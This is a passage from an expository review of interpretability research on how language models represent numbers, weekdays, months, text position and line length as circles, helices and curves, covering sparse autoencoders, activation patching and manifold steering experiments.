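Dalili and Mahdavi trained such an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of six atoms each and 20 blocks active at a time. A linear classifier using the block that best detected a concept family, such as weekdays or countries, identified the member 86% of the time. A classifier using up to six atoms from the best ordinary autoencoder was correct 69% of the time. In Mistral 7B, a single block contained the complete ring of months.

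*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the idea on artificial sums of manifolds. The best block for each manifold explained 93% to 97% of the manifold's variance, while the best atom of a TopK autoencoder explained about 53%. Published versions of the mixture model and another method, SMIXAE, broke up or collapsed the manifolds. In the vision model DINOv3, most concepts the blocks recovered had two to four dimensions, and some represented lighting and shadows.

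Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested one of these versions independently. Their data contained 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds, four of them active at a time. They also grouped an ordinary autoencoder's atoms after training, by two methods. The average share of variance recovered was:

| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
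|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Atoms grouped after training | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks did better but still split some manifolds, usually between two blocks in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Which manifolds split depended on the random starting point, and each one stayed whole in at least one of ten runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete during training, which raised the share of manifolds recovered well from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, most features were still spread over several blocks.

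Block size is another assumption. If every block has three atoms, up to three unrelated linear features could share a block. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three atoms, training failed to match them to features of the right size under any of the four selection rules they used. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from the objects in an image, which could help in vision but has no obvious equivalent for text.

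Temporal designs address a different problem from recovering manifolds. They use token order to find features that persist through a passage, such as its topic, and these features need not form a curve.

### The case for ordinary autoencoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve most of their geometry, even if it splits a manifold across many atoms. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama. The atoms pointed in different directions from one autoencoder to another, but their patterns of activity on a given manifold matched closely. Much of the well-known instability of autoencoders could therefore come from their tiling the same manifolds in different ways.

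Block designs also have drawbacks. Replacing GPT-2's activations with reconstructions from Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks preserved 98.7% of the model's predictive performance on their scale, compared with 99.6% or more for ordinary autoencoders. A language model that used written descriptions to predict when features would be active scored 83% for blocks and 86% to 88% for single atoms, perhaps because a block can cover a whole temperature scale, which is harder to describe than "cold weather".

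Goodfire still considers ordinary sparse autoencoders useful for decomposing activations, provided researchers remember their limits. Strengthening a single atom to steer a model can push an activation off a curved manifold instead of along it. Grouping atoms after training works worst when features occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do in ordinary text.

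## Intervention experiments on numbers

Earlier work on small networks had shown how they can use circles to do arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network placed the numbers on five circles, each with a different frequency and so a different order, and added the angles of the two inputs, much as the hour hand of a clock moves from ten to one in three hours. Removing these five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and found another, the pizza, which averages the two input points. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles,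 so the network can get the sum from that line. If the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't determine a line, so pizza networks combine several circles. Both algorithms start from the same circle of inputs, so a plot of that circle can't show which one a network uses.

### The number helix

Language models usually add numbers that don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that they use circles anyway, together with a line. In their account, the activation for a number a is a linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

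cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each sine and cosine pair is a Fourier feature that gives the number's position within a fixed period. With only one pair, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, which circles while rising steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four pairs a generalized helix.

To encode 27, we turn its remainder for each period into an angle. For period 10 the remainder is 7, which is seven tenths of a turn, or 252 degrees. The full code is

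27, (−1, 0), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.31, −0.95), (−0.13, 0.99).

To add 5, we add the angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 5 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° = 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° = 72° | Units digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 18° | 115.2° | 32 |

A network has coordinates instead of angles, but it can get the same result by multiplying and adding them. On the circle with period 10, 5 is at (−1, 0), so the coordinates of the sum are

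cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95.

This point is at 72 degrees, two tenths of a turn, so the units digit is 2. The method needs no carrying, because the circle with period 100 already gives 32, and the linear term distinguishes 32 from 132.

A number line is simpler than a set of circles, but it must be very precise to support addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, which still corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6. For sums below 100, adding numbers on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Small errors do less harm on circles with short periods because neighbouring numbers are further apart. They are separated by 3.6 degrees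 on the circle with period 100, 36 degrees with period 10 and 180 degrees with period 2.

### Patching the helix into a model

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them, respectively. To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave them a problem such as 61 + 5 and replaced the activation at 61 with the activation the helix predicts for 27. They measured how much this raised the logit of 32, the model's score for that answer before scores are converted into probabilities.

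For comparison, they also patched in the whole activation for 27, its first nine principal components, or a fitted polynomial with nine terms. The largest increases at any layer of GPT-J were:

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
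| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the whole activation's effect, and PCA recovered about 74%. PCA is a demanding comparison because it doesn't assume any particular shape. The four circles without the line scored 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect. PCA did better on the last three tasks, which suggests that the helix leaves out something those tasks require.

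The helix also passed several controls. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers, it still beat PCA on the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. When they fitted the circle with period 100 without the numbers ending in 3, those numbers still fell roughly where they belonged. The gaps on this circle are therefore meaningful, unlike the gaps between weekdays in ordinary text.

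In GPT-J, attention heads copied the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then built a helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of its performance. This is good evidence that the neurons read the helix, but they could not isolate the step that adds the angles, so the evidence for the clock algorithm is indirect. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

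GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The numbers 22, 32 and 42 have the same position on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so an answer that is off by 10 still matches the correct answer on all three circles. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the problem required carrying, which suggests that failures to carry don't explain them.

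### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had noticed similar mistakes in Llama 3 8B. When the model added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. If the model stored only a number's size, with some noise, most wrong answers should be close to the right one.

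Probes for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Each probe maps an activation to a circle with ten positions, one for each value of a digit. Together, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was no more than about 20%. A probe for the whole number, which used one circle with 2,000 positions, was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe could fail even if the models encode size roughly.

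As with the weekdays, a successful circular probe doesn't prove that the digits form a circle. Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these digit representations. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and flipped the number's activation in layer 3 along the two directions of one digit's probe. This moves the digit half a turn around the probe's circle, so flipping the tens digit should change 375 to 325.

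The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Editing along a single direction for the number's value succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the answer, but Llama may also store the number in other ways or have copied some of the information elsewhere before layer 3.

The digit circles are largely consistent with the helix. The circle for the units digit is the helix's circle with period 10. On the circle with period 100, the numbers from 20 to 29 span one tenth of a turn, so a probe could read the tens digit from that circle.

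### Exact digits and rough size

Models also seem to arrange numbers by size, with larger numbers closer together. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) ran PCA on the activations for numbers near successive powers of ten and compared the gaps between them along the first component. The factor by which the gaps grow would be 10 on an ordinary number line and 1 on a logarithmic scale. In six models, it was between 0.54 and 1.33. The numbers were almost in the right order in five of the models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

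The measured spacing depends on the method. A supervised method, which finds the direction that best predicts the numbers, gave a factor of 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Mistral 7B, though the Mistral figure is very uncertain. A linear probe can therefore miss the compression that PCA finds. Number length is also a confound, because the logarithm of a power of ten rises with its number of digits. In Pythia-2.8B, random letter strings of matching lengths gave almost the same factor as numbers (0.53 and 0.54).

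*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) separated the effect of a number's size from that of its number of digits by comparing the distances between the representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, these distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with differences in the numbers' logarithms, and at 0.51 to 0.69 with ordinary differences. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. But these numbers could hardly reveal any circles, because all but one of those above 10 were multiples of 10, which share a single point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

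Cacioli then pushed Llama's activations along a direction for size while the model compared two quantities. In layer 5 this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a random direction did. In layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only slightly larger than that of a random direction.

These accounts are compatible, because one activation can contain both a compressed line for rough size and circles for exact digits. The line is enough to judge that 700 is much more than 30, and the circles distinguish 31 from 32. The helix includes such a line for 0 to 99 but may not extend further, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100.

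### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models don't use a general algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, they found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of the models' performance. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, or to an input within a certain range. Each rule supports many answers, but together the rules favour the correct answer.

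An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that the models are unlikely to have a separate algorithmic mechanism.

A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 3 follows a simple rule, but it is weaker evidence against a clock than it seems, because a clock with period 10 could also contain such a neuron. To distinguish simple rules from a clock, we need to know whether neurons with the same period together produce the right angle.

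Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2% of the layer's total, that use circles to add numbers. The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector to the plane of its group's circle, and the vectors add up to one that points at the sum. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer's MLP instead lowered it only to 86%. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Llama uses the same neurons to add to months and weekdays.

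The two accounts are therefore partly compatible, because each neuron looks like a heuristic but each group of neurons computes the sum on one circle. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and the heuristics account also covers multiplication and division, where the helix did less well. They also had to make the circles ten times larger than usual to steer the model to a chosen sum. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language summary of the work, acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete.

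### Fourier peaks without readable digits

Researchers often look for number circles with a Fourier transform, which shows how strongly the representations repeat at each period. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined that had learned from ordinary text. The same peaks appeared even in a list of how often each number occurs, which can't contain a circle because it has only one value for each number.

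They trained several small models on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from the number embeddings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored about 0 even though its Fourier peak at period 10 was higher. Such a peak shows only that the average embedding differs between last digits. If the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit are too spread out, the ten groups overlap and no probe can separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used a Fourier transform to choose their periods, so their patching results are much stronger evidence than the peaks.

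Whether the digits become readable also depends on the training text. The transformer's score fell to 45 when no training sequence contained more than one number, to 29 when Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers between passages, and to about 0 when they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies. A readable code therefore requires information about which words and numbers occur together, as the ring of months does. The peaks hardly changed in any of these tests, so they require only the frequencies of the numbers.

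Models can also learn a digit code from addition alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and the embeddings developed near-perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the task did not require modular arithmetic, and no such code emerged. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on month arithmetic sharpened the model's existing circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

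A Fourier transform can also miss a circle if it takes the numbers in the wrong order. Earlier studies found that networks multiplying modulo a prime used all frequencies instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain if we order the numbers as successive powers of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the sixth, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents, which the network does with a clock.

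## Intervention experiments on weekdays, months and other curves

Finding the day two days after Saturday requires addition that wraps around, and small networks trained on such sums rotate points around circles. Language models arrange weekdays and months in rings, so they might answer calendar questions by rotating around those rings. Between 2024 and 2026, four teams tested the weekday ring by changing activations along it or at the places where a model would use it. The ring affects the answer, but in Llama 3.1 8B the addition happens elsewhere, and the gaps between the days seem to be empty.

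### Writing a new day onto the ring

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of a weekday and a number of days from one to seven, and similar prompts about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the 49 weekday problems and 143 of the 144 month problems, while Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. Both models failed at plain modular sums such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their success with months doesn't come from a general skill at modular arithmetic.

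To locate the ring, they took the activations at the day's name, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear probe that sends each day α to its corner c(α) of a regular heptagon. They then replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(α′) − PWx̄),

where x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, W projects onto the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is the map back from the plane to the components, and α′ is the new day. The edit starts from the average activation and moves it within the ring's plane until the probe gives exactly the new day. It also erases whatever else the activation contained about the original day, which the model might otherwise use as a backup.

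In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the top five components. By layers 15 to 17, the model had already copied the day to the last token, so editing the activation at the day's name had little effect on the answer.

Editing the plane that the sparse autoencoder search had found in Mistral also worked. At layer 8, the new answer's logit exceeded the original answer's by an average of 2.01 with this plane and 2.58 with the PCA probe. When Engels and colleagues applied both edits at layer 6 without refitting them, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the PCA probe gave none. This favours the unsupervised search, because a plane that the model uses should change little between nearby layers.

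These results are strong evidence that the model uses the ring's plane to identify the day mentioned in the prompt. They aren't evidence of rotation, because a model that used the plane only to identify the day and then looked up the answer in a 49-entry table would respond to the edits in the same way.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the ring, and found that Mistral's top answer depended on the angle. They recorded only the top answer, which would divide the plane into wedges whether the model's behaviour changed gradually or abruptly at the edges. Their main evidence for continuity was that the phrases "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's activation towards the previous or next day. They plotted these shifts but didn't test whether the shifts affected any output.

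### August as the number 8

On a ring, the step from December to January is no different from the step from April to May. If a model rotates around the ring, it should find both equally easy. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to count forward by up to two full cycles, and it did much worse when the answer passed the end of a cycle:

| Accuracy | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
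| Answer within the same cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Answer past the end of the cycle | 55% | 65% | 61% |

Questions that pass the end also involve larger sums, which explains part of the gap. But even when the answer fell in the next year, accuracy on months was only 68%.

To find where the model does the calculation, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace whose contents researchers can swap between prompts. If the columns of R are the subspace's directions, and h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two prompts, the swap changes h₁ to

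h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁).

Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. Swapping only the starting month into the first prompt should change the answer to December, two months after October. The search adjusts R until such swaps work, and the researchers then test R on new pairs of prompts.

Swapping the starting value or the number of steps at the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, worked 93% to 99% of the time in all three calendar tasks. Immediately after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often. Swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. So this MLP seems to combine the two inputs into an answer.

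Feucht and colleagues found a ring at the name of the day or month in every layer, but at the last token they found no ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Before that ring appears, the model represents the answer as an ordinary number. When they patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered February, the 14th month counting from January. Across the three calendar tasks, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

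In the other direction, patching the answer from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made the model output 14 (8 + 6). Over 60% of patches from month questions gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, and none produced the name of a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar sums are small, so the model never has to specify the hundreds digit. The clearest evidence against rotation is that the model gave 3 after one patch and 15 after another, although both sums correspond to March and would be the same point on a ring of months.

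It also explains many of the mistakes. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. In 63% of patches from month questions that it had answered incorrectly, the sum was correct, so the model can often add the numbers but then fails to convert the sum into a month.

The addition uses the 28 neurons that also add ordinary numbers. These neurons work on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Months use 16 neurons, weekdays 15 and hours 26, by the same criterion that picked out the 28, and all but one of these neurons are among the 28. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two weighted sums of the activation's entries. In one neuron with period 5, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large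 for six hours after 15:00, and the answer, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Goodfire suggests that training encourages this kind of reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters.

The explanation fits weekdays less well. Patching a weekday answer into an addition problem gave numbers that were four too high, as if Monday were 5. But when Feucht and colleagues steered the sum's circles directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for this. They also didn't determine how the model converts 14 into February, and they tested only one model, and only on questions that count forward.

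The patching results from 2024 are still valid, because changing the ring at "August" changes which month the model turns into a number. But they no longer support the idea that the model computes by moving around the ring. Mistral 7B may work differently, since nobody has repeated the full analysis on it.

### Steering along a fitted curve

The late ring at the last token represents the answer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied it in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They asked questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, computed a centroid for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the centroids. If u is a position along the curve, s(u) is the activation at that position. To steer from one answer to another, they compared two paths, with t going from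 0 to 1:

linear steering: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

manifold steering: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Here h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve. For weekdays, the straight path cuts across the inside of the ring.

Under manifold steering, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. Under linear steering, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of words unrelated to the task was higher than that of any single answer.

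They measured this with a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary output probabilities. Taking the square root of each probability turns an output into a point, and the distance between two such points measures how much the outputs differ. The researchers could then compare distances between answers on the two curves. They also measured how far each steered output q was from the nearest output p on the second curve, using

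−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

which is 0 when the two are identical.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distance, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distance, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from ordinary outputs, manifold steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from ordinary outputs, linear steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

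The correlation of 0.99 for weekdays is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the order of the days for both curves, and any two closed curves with seven roughly even steps have nearly proportional distances along them. The lower correlations for straight-line distances are more informative. On a flat, regular ring, straight-line distances would correlate with distances around the ring at about 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The measured correlations were well below that, at 0.89 and 0.53, so the real curves must bend through further dimensions or have uneven steps.

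Manifold steering also doesn't fully reproduce the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, its departure of 0.34 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Linear steering's departure of 0.93 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.39.

The reverse experiment is better evidence that the curve matters. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months the figures were 0.75 and 0.32, and for ages only 0.47 and 0.24. The search was limited to 32 principal components of the model's ordinary activations, which made a match somewhat easier.

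To test a two-dimensional case, they placed arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, and steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the row while leaving the column almost unchanged. These words have no such arrangement in ordinary text, so the model must have built the surface from the prompt. In the network that predicts images of a rolling car, distances along the activation curve matched those along the output curve at 0.99, but straight-line distances matched at only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so activations for two distant car positions can be close together.

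So the late ring controls the answer, even though Llama did the addition several layers earlier. But few layers remain after the edit, so the activation affects the output almost directly, which makes a smooth response much easier to get.

Fitting these curves requires labelled answers, the order of those answers, and a decision about whether the ends of the curve should join. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fitted curve with a learned encoder, a network that maps activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs. A straight line between two points corresponds to a curved path through the activations. The method needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven day names, but no labels for individual prompts.

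On the same four tasks, Oozeer and colleagues' method reduced the departure from ordinary outputs 12-fold for weekdays and 2.4-fold for months, but did worse than existing methods for letters and ages. They trained the encoder on differences between outputs and scored it on outputs, so its success is weak evidence of a curve in the activations. They explicitly don't claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because their data consist of a finite number of clusters.

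### Beliefs about a mean

Models can also represent quantities that vary continuously, unlike the seven weekdays. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The predictions therefore reveal the mean and standard deviation the model has inferred.

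Activations for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, lay on a smooth curve. Activations for lists with standard deviations from 20 to 200, all with a mean of 500, lay on another. A list can also have a mean between the measured values, such as 317, so points between those values on the curve correspond to possible inputs.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move the model's inferred mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 moved the mean but made the spread much too wide. Steering along a curve through the intermediate centroids kept the standard deviation close to 100. This demonstration is more precise than the one with weekdays because the researchers could measure the unwanted side effect. A variant that steered with the weights of trained probes also preserved the spread, but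 only for means between about 300 and 500.

A wide spread can also occur naturally, however. In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So the model's state leaves the curve of constant spread on its own when the evidence changes. Manifold steering gives researchers cleaner control, but it doesn't necessarily follow the path the state would take without intervention.

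Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the displacements along the two curves. This suggests that the two quantities form one curved surface instead of two separate features. The experiments cover only numbers, and it is much harder to find a quantity in ordinary language that researchers can vary in the same controlled way.

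### Testing the gaps between the days

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weekday ring is continuous, using prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They fitted the same kind of curve as in the manifold steering experiments, but at the weekday's name in layer 2, so that most of the model's computation came after the edit.

If the ring of weekdays were a continuous scale, equal steps around it should have roughly equal effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, steps close to a day had little effect on later activations or on the output, while steps in the gaps between days had large effects, so the response looked like a staircase. Steering in layer 28 instead gave a much smoother response. Repeating the test with weekday questions from the manifold steering study again gave a staircase at the weekday's name in layer 2 and a smooth response at the answer position in layer 28. Smooth behaviour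 near the output therefore doesn't show that the model represents days on a continuous scale.

They also mapped how strongly a tiny change at each point in and around the ring affects layer 28. The map has seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extend inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. For movement around the ring, the gaps between days were 3.7 times as sensitive as the days in Llama and 6.7 times in Mistral 7B, but only 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. With movement in all directions combined, the ratios were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 respectively.

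Removing the seven day names from the model's output weakened the staircase pattern but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that the pattern doesn't only reflect those names being in the vocabulary. The pattern also fits the addition mechanism, in which later layers need to identify a particular day before they can assign it a number.

Time of day was the most promising candidate for what the points between days on the ring might represent. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave a clock time and a day, and reproduced the shifts that had suggested a continuous ring. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

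They then tested whether the small remaining shift matters, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move along a separate direction from early to late changed it by one to two hours. This is strong evidence against the 2024 interpretation, at least in Llama, which represents time of day but not as a position between two days.

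Points between the days might also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. In the small networks trained on Mess3, for example, an uncertain belief lies between the corners of a triangle. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring but stayed lined up with one day or the other. Averaging these activations would give a point between the two days, far from most of the activations, so a centroid can make a gap look occupied. The result is clearest for days two or three steps apart, because activations for neighbouring days were too close to separate cleanly.

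Finally, they looked for activations in the gaps using nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The gaps seemed full at first, because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. To separate the effect of the day from that of the surrounding text, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters, which shows that different texts mostly move the whole ring and rarely move a day around it.

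Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the high sensitivity between days could depend on how they drew the curve through the gaps. They also note that researchers don't fully understand why some regions have low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that occur in normal use. Finally, they acknowledge testing only weekdays, which are especially likely to show separate states because they come in seven separate values, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

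Some number representations are better candidates for continuous curves. Kantamneni and Tegmark found, for example, that the gaps on GPT-J's circle with period 100 are meaningful, and possible inputs lie all along Llama 3.2's curve for inferred means. But Sarfati and colleagues steered along that curve in the last layer, where even weekdays respond fairly smoothly. Repeating the experiment in an early layer would show whether the model treats the mean as a continuous quantity throughout its computation.

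## A full computation traced: text position and line length

One of the first curves researchers noticed in a language model represents position in the text. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 input positions and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) ran PCA on these vectors in nine versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, three components captured about 90% of the variance. The positions formed a clear helix in every version except GPT-2 XL.

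Readers of the post suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because the same rotation and shift work from any position. A straight line would also allow this, but it would need some very long vectors. Gibson (2025) found that the vectors' lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, which fits this idea but doesn't test it.

The helix is weak evidence of how models represent concepts, because GPT-2 receives its position vectors as input rather than computing position from the text. Modern models don't add such vectors. The number of characters since the last line break is a more informative example, because the model isn't given it and has to compute it. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this number and uses it to predict where a line will end.

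### One line with numbers

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word doesn't fit, although the tokens it receives don't include their length. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places.

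In the main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. That would bring the line to 52, so the model should predict a line break. If the sentence were about element 50, "tin" would need only five characters and would fit.

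The model also has to infer the width. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52. Haiku keeps track of four quantities:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far | 42 | Curve in six dimensions |
| Line width | About 50 | Similar curve, at the line-break tokens |
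| Characters remaining | About 8 | Curve in two dimensions |
| Length of the next word | 10 | Curve nearly perpendicular to the one for characters remaining |

### Adding up token lengths

The vector that Haiku assigns to each token already encodes the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affected the count four times as much as the MLPs did.

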